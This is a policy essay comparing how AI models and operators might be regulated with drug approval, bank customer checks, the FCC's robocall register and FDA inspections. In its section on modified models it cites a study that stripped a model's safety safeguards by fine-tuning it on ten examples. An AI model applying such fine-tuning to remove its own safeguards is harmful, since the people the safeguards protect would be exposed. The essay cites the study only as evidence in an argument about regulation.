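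None of the four has a fixed limit on the number of licences, but a vague criterion can have the same effect. Since 1935, American law has required federal officials to consider a community's need for a new bank. In *Entry in Commercial Banking* (1965), Peltzman estimated that such restrictions had cut the number of new banks roughly in half.

A licence for the firm and a licence for the product burden newcomers in different ways. Bank regulators examine the founders, their money and their plans, which favours people with a record in banking. The FDA inspects factories and collects reports of side effects, but it mainly examines the evidence for each drug, so an unknown company with a good trial can succeed. However, a company needs a new approval for each product, which would be a heavy burden for a small AI developer that released a new version every month.

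Licensing AI companies in stages, as Britain does with banks, would help a start-up that can't raise money without a licence. It works in banking because depositors can't lose more than £50,000 at a bank that holds only £50,000 in deposits. A cap on use would similarly limit some harms from AI. If a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, a regulator that allows it 20,000 conversations can expect about two. The same cap would do little about a model that can help design a pathogen, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

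### Approving a model like a medicine

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy between regulating drugs and regulating AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a developer to run a minimum of experiments before the government decides whether to license the product, based at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly.

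One reason is that a regulator must first define the product. A pill contains the same molecule wherever a patient takes it, but a model's behaviour changes with its instructions and tools, and the developer may update it next week. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that several firms share the work, so the company that applies for approval may not control how others use the model.

Drug trials measure known kinds of harm in the people who take the drug, but a regulator of AI may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are. AI can also harm people who have never used the model, so a trial with 1,000 willing users would reveal little about the risk to everyone else.

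Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, and they expect regulators to learn from other AI rules and from better tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more optimistic and calls for serious consideration of an approval system that would begin once the government has built the necessary expertise. It notes that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. That shows the agency can assess software, but most of these devices have a narrow purpose, such as finding a tumour on a scan. A general chatbot has no set list of uses to test.

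### When is a modified model the same model?

Many hosts and operators could offer an approved open-weight model if they didn't have to repeat the developer's tests. An exact copy of a model would be easier to verify than a generic drug, because a host could show that the digital fingerprint of its files matched the approved version's. Officials would then need to check only the rest of the installation, such as its filters and instructions.

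Hosts often compress a model, though, and operators train it further on their own data. The size of such a change is a poor measure of its importance. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

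A regulator could instead compare the two models' answers, but it has no test as convenient as the blood test used to compare drugs. If two drugs deliver the same molecule to the blood in the same amounts, doctors can expect the same effect. A model's good results on one test are much weaker evidence of how it will do on another, as He and colleagues found with the version of Llama that did well on knowledge but badly on multi-step reasoning.

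Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. If a modified model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, a regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If the model then answers a million questions a year, it could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers.

A series of small changes can also erode equivalence. If an approved model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and each new version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the tenth new version could refuse only 89 percent. Something similar has happened with medical devices, many of which reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced a metal hip joint back through a long chain of such comparisons. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial, and the maker recalled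 it after too many of the joints failed. Generic drugs avoid this problem because each maker compares its product with an official reference, normally the original drug. An AI regulator could require the same.

The FDA has a more flexible arrangement for devices that use AI. A maker can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. An operator that retrained a chatbot every month on new housing rules could work under a similar plan, and would need a full review only if it added something outside the plan, such as letting the chatbot send letters by itself.

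The original developer would have to let others rely on its evidence. Drug companies get a period of protection in return, but a developer that publishes its model for free has already given up the exclusive right to sell it, so it may lose little by also sharing its safety tests. A closed developer would lose more, but nobody else could run its model without its permission.

A rival that trains its own model from scratch would gain least from equivalence. Even if the two models got the same scores, they might fail in different ways, so the rival would need a full set of tests, as a company with a new molecule does. Equivalence would therefore increase the number of hosts and operators more than the number of developers.

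## Do identity checks by suppliers shut out small customers?

An operator with an approved model still has to find a supplier willing to rent it chips. Supporters of supplier checks think a basic identity check is too cheap to keep anyone out. Critics expect suppliers to drop small customers, as some banks have done. The American plan to make cloud companies verify foreign customers never became a rule, so the best evidence comes from banks, which have vetted their customers for decades.

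### Why a bank turns away honest customers

American banks must follow the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws against money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as honest income. When a company opens an account, the bank must verify the company's identity and find out who ultimately owns or controls it (its "beneficial owners"). The bank must also learn what the account is for, rate the risk, and monitor the account while it is open. If it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it generally has to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

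A bank that fails in these duties can face large fines. HSBC was fined $1.9 billion for money laundering in 2012. *Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), reports that BNP Paribas owed $8.9 billion in 2014 for violating American sanctions but had set aside only $1.1 billion. A bank usually pays no penalty for refusing an honest customer, unless it breaks discrimination law.

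Suppose that a small money-transfer firm and a supermarket chain each have a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of laundering money without the bank noticing, and that the fine would be $10 million. The expected fine is $2,000 a year for each.

| | Money-transfer firm | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from the account | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Checks and monitoring | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Expected fine | $2,000 | $2,000 |
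| Bank's profit | −$500 | $44,000 |

The bank keeps the supermarket and refuses the money-transfer firm, though they are equally honest. More careful checks don't help, because even if another $1,500 of checking halved the risk, it would save the bank only $1,000 in expected fines, and the bank would lose $1,000 a year on the firm instead of $500. So the bank turns away all such firms, though in an average year 4,999 out of 5,000 of them have done nothing wrong.

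### What the checks cost

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated what 11 banks spent on these duties in 2018. The amounts ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. Spending averaged about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6 percent at the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but one would expect this pattern if part of the cost is fixed.

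Vetting a new customer was cheap, at an average of $15 per account. The largest of the 11 banks paid the most, $44. Staff took more than an hour to vet a business account, about twice as long as a personal one, partly because of the ownership checks.

Looking for suspicious behaviour could cost far more than checking identity. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Another spent almost $18,000 on each of its two reports, both about possible fraud involving older customers. A law requiring compute providers to verify a name and address might therefore cost them little per customer, but a duty to watch for misuse could make small customers unprofitable.

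Ten of the 11 banks told GAO they saved on compliance by limiting what they offered or whom they served. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money-transfer firms. One chose not to open a branch near a college because monitoring its many foreign students would be expensive. A credit union instead charged money services businesses a monthly fee towards the cost of monitoring them.

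When small banks lose business to large ones, small customers don't necessarily suffer. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) examined what happened when American authorities tightened enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules. In counties more exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank and large banks grew. Total lending fell no more there than elsewhere, and small businesses grew. Comparing counties helps separate the effects of enforcement from those of national trends such as new technology, but the study covers enforcement of all the rules, not just identity checks.

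Small firms did worse in Colombia, according to an earlier study that Slutzky also worked on. An anti-laundering policy there reduced deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that relied on those deposits then lent less in other areas, where employment and the number of firms fell. Small firms that depended on these banks lost sales and invested less. The outcomes may differ because large American banks replaced the lending that small ones gave up, whereas in Colombia the money left the banks.

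### Money-transfer firms that lost their accounts

Money-transfer firms send money for people who often have no bank account, such as migrants supporting their families. The firms need bank accounts themselves but bring banks little profit. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) surveyed a sample of 406 American banks. Of the 86 that had money-transfer firms as customers and answered the question, 40 had closed at least one such firm's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money laundering.

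Banks in the survey reported closing 1,098 money-transfer firms' accounts in 2016, less than 3 percent of the total. A single very large bank closed 601 of them. The banks still had about 41,000 open at the end of the year. These figures leave out firms that banks refused from the start. Fewer than half of the banks in the sample responded, and too few of them served money-transfer firms for the results to describe the whole industry.

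Of the 40 banks that closed money-transfer firms' accounts, 30 cited suspicious activity reports about the customer and 28 said the customer had failed to provide information, which are reasons to drop a particular firm. But of the 29 banks that limited how many such accounts they would hold, 21 said this type of customer attracted more attention from regulators and 20 said compliance made it unprofitable. These reasons apply to every money-transfer firm, however honest. Banks have an interest in blaming regulators, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of counties.

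Some of the banks' fears seem reasonable, though. One bank told GAO that examiners had rated it high-risk when it went from one money services business customer to two. An examiner described small banks that took on money-transfer firms after a larger bank had dropped them, then closed the accounts on learning how much monitoring they required. But a community bank with 80 such firms satisfied its examiners, so a supplier that specialises in risky customers may be able to serve them well.

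### Countries that lost their banking links

A bank in Samoa can't easily have an account with every bank in the world, so it relies on a few large foreign banks, called correspondents, to make payments for it. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) used payment messages to show that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The value of payments rose over the same period, so a lack of business does not explain the decline.

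Pacific islands lost the largest share of their correspondent banking links. Between 2011 and 2022 the number fell by 62.6 percent in Melanesia and 54 percent in Polynesia, about twice the rate in Southeast Asia, according to Trade Finance Global, a trade publication. A small country also has fewer links to lose before it is cut off. In 2018, 15 jurisdictions had fewer than 20 correspondent relationships, and BIS's *New correspondent banking data* notes that most of them were small island territories.

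Identity checks explain only part of this. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and 22 percent because of compliance or reputation. About a third said that some relationships were no longer profitable, in some cases because of the cost of checks, so the 22 percent figure probably understates the effect of regulation. In Rice and von Peter's comparison of countries, a country's size made little difference to the rate at which it lost relationships. Corruption and weak controls on money laundering mattered more, though they call their analysis preliminary.

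Official warnings give a cleaner test. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* compares countries near the cutoff for listing and finds that listing reduces the money flowing in. Countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, so suppliers evidently find it easier to drop a whole class of customers than to take them back.

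Borchert and her colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, comparing firms near a branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent with similar firms elsewhere. Firms near an affected branch exported less, replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales, and eventually cut jobs. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most, and some firms closed, according to the journal version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues. The comparison isolates the effect of losing a correspondent but can't show why the correspondent left. The researchers attribute the departures to stricter enforcement after the BNP Paribas fine.

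### What investigators get in return

American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, but nobody knows how many were useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found in 2018 that a median of 4 percent of reports led investigators to contact the bank that had filed them. That figure understates how often reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting anyone. They searched it for about 133,000 cases in 2018. In GAO's survey of staff at six federal agencies, more than 72 percent had used bank reports in their work, and most of those users knew of no other source as quick.

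It is unclear whether this reduces crime. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny found in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that international assessments of countries' controls led authorities to detect 37 percent more money laundering but had no measurable effect on fraud or trafficking. According to the University of Maryland, a study co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter found no evidence that laundering had declined since 1989. Laundering is hard to measure, so a modest decline could have escaped notice.

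Identity checks on AI customers may be useful even without the reporting that banks do. Banks file reports partly because an investigator doesn't know which of thousands of banks a suspect uses. With a harmful chatbot, the investigator can usually start from the website and trace the company that hosts it. That company needs to have the customer's verified name on file, but it doesn't need to have reported anything beforehand. An AI law could therefore require identity checks, which are the cheap part of a bank's work, and leave out most of the expensive monitoring.

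### Remedies that banks have tried

Making checks cheaper is the least controversial remedy. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to verify a company's owners every time it opened another account. Banks must still verify them when a company opens its first account, or when they have reason to doubt what they were told, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. The change saves banks work on existing customers but doesn't help a firm that can't get a first account.

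India went further for individuals, who can open a small account with minimal documents if the balance never exceeds 50,000 rupees, or under $600. The share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 80 percent in 2017, according to World Bank surveys. Simpler checks explain only part of that rise, because the government was also running a huge campaign to open accounts, and many of the accounts went unused.

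Regulators can also make the fine less likely. Since 2005 they have told American banks to judge money services businesses individually, but GAO found several banks whose policies still rated all of them high-risk. Examiners were also unsure how much checking to expect from banks. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a firmer commitment, under which a bank that had properly established its compliance programme would face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, as McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains. If such a rule halved the expected fine in the example, the bank would make $500 a year from the money-transfer firm and have a reason to keep it as a customer.

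Another approach is to penalise suppliers for turning away honest firms. A $600 penalty would make refusing such a firm more expensive than serving it. European law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account, though a bank must refuse if opening one would break money-laundering laws. France extends the right to companies, and its central bank can require a particular bank to serve them. Despite these rights, the European Banking Authority was still warning in 2022 that banks were shutting out asylum seekers, charities and payment firms.

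Reusable identifiers could spare each bank from repeating the same work. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, links to a public record of a company's name, address and parent companies. More than two million organisations have one, largely because financial rules require it for certain trades. But the code doesn't prove that the person using it works for the company, and each bank is still responsible for its own checks. Examiners told the US Government Accountability Office that banks could not even use state and federal inspections of money-transfer firms in place of their own checks.

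The United States has largely abandoned its register of beneficial owners. Companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and owners. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent, and FinCEN will delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the country must still report their foreign owners. The Treasury says the change frees millions of law-abiding owners from paperwork. It also leaves banks with no federal list to check against when they ask a company who owns it. Britain, by contrast, accepted unverified entries in its public register for years but began requiring directors and owners to prove their identities in November 2025.

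### A small AI operator refused computing power

Suppose a compute provider earns $300 a year from the tenants' letter service and spends $15 on checking its identity. If the fine for missing a dangerous customer is $10 million, the provider loses money on average unless the chance of a fine is below about 1 in 35,000 a year. For an operator this small, the size of the fine matters far more than the cost of the check. The most useful remedy is therefore a clear limit on liability. A provider that has verified the customer, kept the record and obeyed any order to cut the customer off should owe nothing for what the customer did.

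A reusable certificate would also help, but only if the law let providers rely on it, and banks' experience with outside inspections is discouraging on that point. India's capped accounts work much like the light checks Egan and Heim suggested for small computing customers. But a cap would do little about a fraudulent chatbot, which needs hardly any computing.

A duty to serve is harder to apply to chips than to bank accounts. A bank can add a customer at almost no cost, but a provider whose chips are all rented out would have to take some from an existing customer. Legislators could instead require providers to treat small customers' orders like anyone else's, and have a regulator find another provider for any small customer they wrongly refuse.

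Banks can also look for suspicious activity in their customers' payments. Cloud companies see less. Allison and Triolo expected that under the 2024 proposal, cloud companies would have to rely on customers to describe their own safety testing and security breaches. And while a money-transfer firm can hardly operate without a bank, a small AI operator can buy a graphics card and run an open-weight model at home. Being refused by a cloud company therefore does less damage to such an operator, but the operator can also avoid the check more easily.

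The closest parallel is correspondent banking, where an exporter depends on its local bank's correspondent much as the pharmacy depends on its host's compute provider. If the provider dropped the host because it didn't know who the host's customers were, the pharmacy and all the host's other customers would lose service at once. Some banks complained to GAO that examiners expected them to know their customers' customers, although the rules didn't require it. An AI law could avoid that confusion by making the host alone responsible for verifying the pharmacy, and protecting the provider as long as it had verified the host.

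## Can one regulator police thousands of operators?

If every host verified its customers, a regulator could identify the operator of almost any AI service that runs on rented chips. It would still have to find out which operators were breaking the rules, and it can investigate only so many. Critics of open entry think this limits how many operators a country can supervise. Supporters reply that a regulator can make other companies do much of the supervision.

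### Ten operators or ten thousand

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh up breaking a rule much as they weigh up a purchase. Let G be what an operator gains by breaking the rule, p the chance that the regulator catches it, and S the sanction. The rule deters the operator if

pS > G.

Suppose skipping safety tests saves an operator $50,000 a year. The regulator can carry out 100 investigations a year, and each one uncovers any violation. If there are ten operators, the regulator can investigate them all, so the probability of catching a violator is p = 1 and any fine above $50,000 is enough to deter violations. If there are 10,000 operators and the regulator chooses at random, p = 0.01 and the fine has to exceed $5 million.

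A legislature can set a $5 million fine without spending anything, but if each operator owns only $1 million, none can pay more than that. With a 1% chance of being fined, an operator's expected loss is $10,000, a fifth of what it saves by cheating. Raising the fine to $500 million would not change that expected loss.

More generally, let the regulator have K investigations a year for N operators, each with assets of A. Then p = K/N (if N is at least K), the largest sanction that matters is A, and the rule deters operators only if

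N < KA/G.

In the example, KA/G = 100 × 1,000,000/50,000 = 2,000, so the regulator can deter just under 2,000 operators. To deter 10,000, it would need to run more than 500 investigations a year or add a non-monetary penalty.

If complaints reliably identified the operators that were cheating, the regulator could investigate only those instead of choosing at random. The chance of a cheat being investigated would then depend on the number of cheats, not the number of operators. With 500 cheats, each would face a 20 percent chance of losing $1 million, which is a good reason to stop. With 5,000, the chance would be 2 percent and the expected loss $20,000, so honest operators would have a reason to start cheating too. The same regulator could therefore end up with few cheats or many, depending on how many operators cheat at the start, which is an argument for enforcing a new law hardest in its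 first years.

### A list that phone companies enforce

American officials have faced this problem with robocalls, automated phone calls, many of them scams. Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026). Thousands of companies carry calls, and a small internet phone company can place huge numbers of them with little equipment.

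In April 2021 the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that carries calls must now file in it, including those that only resell another company's service. The FCC's proposals in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (July 2026) put the number of filings at over 11,000 and growing.

In its filing, a company gives its name, address and related companies, and names at least one individual who owns or runs it. It states whether it has adopted a system for authenticating caller ID, and uploads a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. It promises to answer "traceback" requests within 24 hours. In a traceback, investigators ask each company that carried a suspicious call where it got the call from, until they reach the source. A company officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury.

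As under Europe's general authorisation, nobody has to approve the company before it starts. The difference is that other phone companies may accept calls only from a company in the database. A call often passes through several companies, and the rule applies to each. If the FCC removes a company, the others normally have two business days to stop accepting its calls, except calls to emergency services. Removal ends the company's business, so it can hurt even a company with no assets, and the FCC doesn't have to collect a fine or even find the company's office.

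### More than 1,200 companies in one day

The FCC required companies in its Robocall Mitigation Database to add information to their filings by 26 February 2024, and more than 2,000 missed the deadline. In December it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed 185 of them in early August 2025 and over 1,200 more on 25 August, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

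The FCC waited a long time, eighteen months, for the missing documents, but it then cut off more companies in a day than it could have taken to court in years, because it relied only on gaps in their filings. The August order also noted that the companies had carried suspected illegal calls and that many had ignored tracebacks, but the FCC didn't have to prove either claim.

The next round of removals was much smaller. On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies, again for failing to correct their filings. When it acts on a company's conduct, it usually has to build a separate case. In June, for example, it removed SK Teleco, which had not properly answered 16 tracebacks and then ignored an order to explain itself.

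So the database makes it easy to punish companies, but it only helps detect faults that show up in the paperwork. Computers can find some of these by comparing lists. According to the FCC, companies state in 6,689 filings that they have at least partly adopted caller-ID authentication, but only 2,143 companies are on the list authorised to use it. Some may share an authorisation with a related company. If that doesn't explain most of the gap, thousands of filings are wrong.

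New FCC rules also set up a channel for rival companies, state officials and the public to report bad filings, as Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) describes. This is a cheap way to raise the chance of catching companies that cheat, though someone still has to read the reports.

Staff remain a bottleneck because an analyst has to review each filing and a lawyer has to assess it, and companies keep updating their filings, as they must within ten business days of any change. The FCC has approved a $100 annual filing fee, but it hasn't come into force. The money will go to the Treasury, and the FCC can't spend it unless Congress agrees.

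Mass removal also catches companies that are merely disorganised. By March 2026 the FCC had provisionally let 35 companies back in while they corrected their filings.

### Companies that come back

Removing a company is a severe sanction only if the people behind it can't start another, and the FCC says they often try. One company it pursued, One Owl Telecom, had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies that had already received warnings.

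The FCC is also looking into "dummy filings", which don't belong to any working phone company. It suspects some people file them in advance so a removed company can quickly resume its calls under a new name. Another company filed the personal details of someone who had nothing to do with it.

Starting a new company is cheap. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), in comments that seven other groups joined, describes a service that sets up an American phone company for $2,000 and accepts cryptocurrency. The price includes a Wyoming company and several of the official registrations it needs. More than fifty entries in the database matched a search for one Wyoming street address. The groups acknowledge that a shared address doesn't prove fraud by any particular company, since honest firms use such addresses too.

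So for someone who hides behind a shell company, the sanction S is roughly $2,000 and a few weeks' delay. Even if the FCC were certain to catch every such company, it would deter only those that expected to earn less than that before they were removed.

### Vetting and letters of credit

In July, the FCC proposed that a filing should count only once officials have accepted and published it. Officials could reject a filing or hold it for review if it seemed incomplete or shared an address, phone number or owner with a removed company. The FCC acknowledges that honest companies may also share offices and suppliers, and asks whether officials should face a deadline for deciding. It also asks whether to ban individuals from the database, so that an owner couldn't simply register another company.

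Officials could then refuse to let a company start, so the register would become a licence. The FCC is considering this power because removing companies from the register hasn't kept the same people out, not because it set out to limit the number of phone companies.

Another proposal would make phone companies put money at risk through a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the FCC if certain conditions are met. If a court ordered a company to pay a fine and it didn't, the FCC could collect from the bank, which would then try to recover the money from the company. A bank won't make such a promise for a stranger, so it would also check who the company was. The FCC hasn't settled on an amount.

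The National Consumer Law Center would let companies choose between a letter of credit, money on deposit and a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay. Bonds for telemarketers typically cost 1 to 10 percent of the amount guaranteed. At those rates, a $100,000 bond would cost a phone company $1,000 to $10,000 a year.

Whether this would deter a swindler depends on how fast the FCC acts. Suppose a shell company cost $2,000 to set up, earns $20,000 a month from scam calls and has left $100,000 with the insurer as security. It loses money if the FCC removes it and collects the full amount within five months. If the FCC takes 18 months, as it did with the missing documents, the company earns $360,000 and still has $258,000 after losing the security and paying its setup costs.

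A bond would also be expensive for honest newcomers, because insurers charge more, or ask for security, when a company has no financial record. The FCC asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years, which would spare established companies and leave the cost to their new competitors. The FCC would also have to make sure that a dummy filing didn't qualify for the exemption just by being in the database for three years.

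### What small phone companies say

Small phone companies support the FCC's aim but object to the cost of complying. NTCA, which represents rural companies with an average of 30 employees, says compliance strains their resources and leaves them to recover the cost from few customers (NTCA 2026). It was commenting on customer checks, but the same companies also have to file in the database. The group generally supported the FCC's efforts in its comments on an earlier plan for a filing fee and higher penalties (NTCA 2024).

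Two other trade groups called some of the 2024 proposals "unnecessarily burdensome" and wanted companies to have a chance to correct their mistakes, according to Communications Daily's *Groups Welcome Proposed Modifications to FCC Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024). Groups that represent larger carriers were more supportive of removals. A coalition quoted in Mondaq's *FCC Robocall Proceeding* warns that separate proposals on caller identification would disproportionately harm small companies.

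None of these comments shows how many companies have closed. The FCC (2026) itself counts the robocall rules among phone companies' most significant continuing obligations, but it expects honest companies to already have most of the information its new proposal would require.

A regulator can't easily exempt small companies. Of 4,049 competitive local phone companies, 3,853 are small by the government's definition, which allows up to 1,500 employees. Exempting them all would leave the FCC supervising fewer than 200 companies, and the exempt ones would include the swindlers.

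### Did illegal calls fall?

The usual figures come from YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software. It estimates all robocalls, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders.

Robocalls peaked in April 2025 and were about 18 percent lower by September, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in September 2025* (2025). September's total was only about 2 percent below August's, so calls in August must already have been about 16 percent below the peak. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that calls were 24 percent below the peak by October, at just under 3.8 billion. Two-thirds of the fall therefore came before the mass removal in August could have had much effect.

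Calls then rose again. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, more than 15 percent above October's total. Of these, 2.13 billion were telemarketing calls or suspected scams. But the total for the previous 12 months was the lowest since September 2022.

The removals may have contributed to the drop in October, or kept later totals lower than they would have been. Monthly totals can't show whether they did, because the FCC, state attorneys general and phone companies were taking other measures at the same time. In its July proposals, the FCC asks how it could isolate the effect of the changes it is considering. One way would be to compare phone companies that had carried many calls for the removed companies with similar ones that hadn't. If illegal calls fell much more at the first group, the removals probably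 worked. If those calls soon increased again, the callers had probably found another route into the phone network.

The database shows that a regulator can keep a list of more than 11,000 companies and cut off over a thousand at once, but nobody has yet shown that this reduces illegal calls.

### Visiting drug factories

Some violations don't show up in filings. A drug factory may have perfect paperwork and dirty equipment, so the FDA has to send inspectors. Factories that make medicines for Americans must register every year, and foreign ones must also name an agent in the United States.

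GAO reported in 2008 that the FDA was inspecting about 8 percent of foreign factories a year. At that rate the FDA would have needed more than 13 years to inspect each of them once, while it inspected American factories about every 2.7 years. The FDA didn't know how many foreign factories there were. About 3,000 had registered, but its import records listed about 6,800. Some factories had registered without selling anything to Americans, possibly because buyers elsewhere mistook registration for approval.

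Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect American drug factories every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. Congress then replaced this with a schedule based on risk, wherever the factory is. The FDA considers how dangerous a drug would be if the factory made it badly, the factory's past violations and recalls, and the time since its last inspection. By 2016, according to GAO, the share of foreign factories that the FDA might never have inspected had fallen from 64 percent to 33 percent, or almost 1,000 of about 3,000.

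Progress depended on staff, and GAO later found that the FDA carried out 36 percent fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it couldn't keep enough inspectors. The quality of inspections also varied. The FDA usually arrived unannounced at American factories but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, which is long enough to clean up.

The FDA can't easily fine a factory in India, but it can stop the factory's medicines at the border. Since 2012, a factory's refusal or delay of an inspection has been enough reason to do so. Like the phone companies' list, this gives foreign firms a reason to cooperate with a regulator that has no power in their country.

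The threat is weaker when patients need the drug, just as it is hard to withdraw a licence from a dominant AI developer. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious violations, including destroyed records, at an Indian factory owned by Intas. The factory made about half of America's cisplatin, a cancer drug. When it stopped production, hospitals ran short, and the FDA had to arrange imports from a Chinese company whose product it hadn't approved.

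An AI regulator could set priorities in the same way. With 100 investigations a year and 10,000 operators, it might spend 80 on the 400 operators whose systems could do the most harm, investigating each one every five years. It would spend the other 20 on operators picked at random from the remaining 9,600, each of which would be investigated once every 480 years on average. That would deter hardly anyone, so the regulator should treat operators as low-risk only if a computer or a customer could notice their violations.

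The regulator could also rely on other agencies' inspectors. The FDA relies on European authorities' inspections of many factories instead of repeating them. State officials already inspect pharmacies, and on the same visit they could check whether a pharmacy keeps its chatbot's logs. Bank, hospital and pharmacy regulators could divide much of the supervision of AI operators among themselves, although each would need someone who understands the logs.

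### What would cut off an AI operator?

AI has no single network that every operator must join. A regulator would have to find other companies whose refusal would hurt.

| Who refuses | What the operator loses | How it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Host or compute provider | Rented models or chips | Rent abroad or buy its own chips |
| App store | New customers on phones | Offer a website |
| Payment company | Income from cards | Use other payments or charge nothing |
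| Businesses that AI agents deal with | The ability to buy or book there | Find businesses that don't check |

Hosts are the nearest equivalent to phone companies. A law could forbid them to serve any operator not on a public register. If the regulator removed the pharmacy from the register, its host would have two days to stop running the chatbot. Hosts could automatically check the register every morning at almost no cost, so this rule would burden small hosts much less than having to judge which customers were dangerous.

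Agents resemble phone calls even more closely. A chatbot can answer questions on its own website without anybody's cooperation, but an agent that orders insulin needs a wholesaler to accept the order. If wholesalers accepted orders only from agents whose operators were on the register, removing an operator from it would stop that operator's agents from buying medicines.

The FCC's experience suggests some details for such a law. Phone companies must still connect emergency calls from a removed company, and a hospital would similarly need time to replace an AI system its doctors rely on. The FCC also proposes requiring removed companies to warn their customers. Warnings would matter even more if the regulator removed a host, because every operator using that host would also lose service.

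The law would also have to state what justifies removal. Cutting off a pharmacy's chatbot over an out-of-date phone number would be harsh, but if the regulator had to prove serious harm each time, it could again handle only 100 cases a year. The regulator could suspend operators for missing paperwork, restore them as soon as they filed it, and permanently remove them only for harmful conduct.

If every business with a chatbot had to register, the list might be far longer than the FCC's, and dummy entries would be harder to spot. A legislature could start with operators in areas such as medicine, credit and housing, or with agents that can spend money.

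### Models on private machines

No host or compute provider can cut off someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, and officials would have no practical way to notice if that person failed to register as required. Finding all such users would require officials to monitor home computers, a drastic intrusion to catch a few offenders. That is another reason to leave private use out of a register.

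Authorities can sometimes find an offender by tracing how the harm reached its victims. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, without needing a register of people who used voice software. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges, and he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay the fine. The authorities could identify Kramer, but it was easier to make the phone company pay.

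The same approach works for fraud that passes through banks and for fake images that spread on social networks. It works badly when the harm doesn't pass through a company that keeps records, or when the harm is too serious for punishment afterwards to be much use. Supervising operators adds little in those cases, so a government has to rely on decisions made before a model's release and on protecting the likely targets.

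### Operators in other countries

A regulator may be able to identify a foreign operator but unable to make it pay a fine. The Dutch privacy authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024, after authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million. Clearview has no office in the European Union and says EU privacy law doesn't apply to it. The Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

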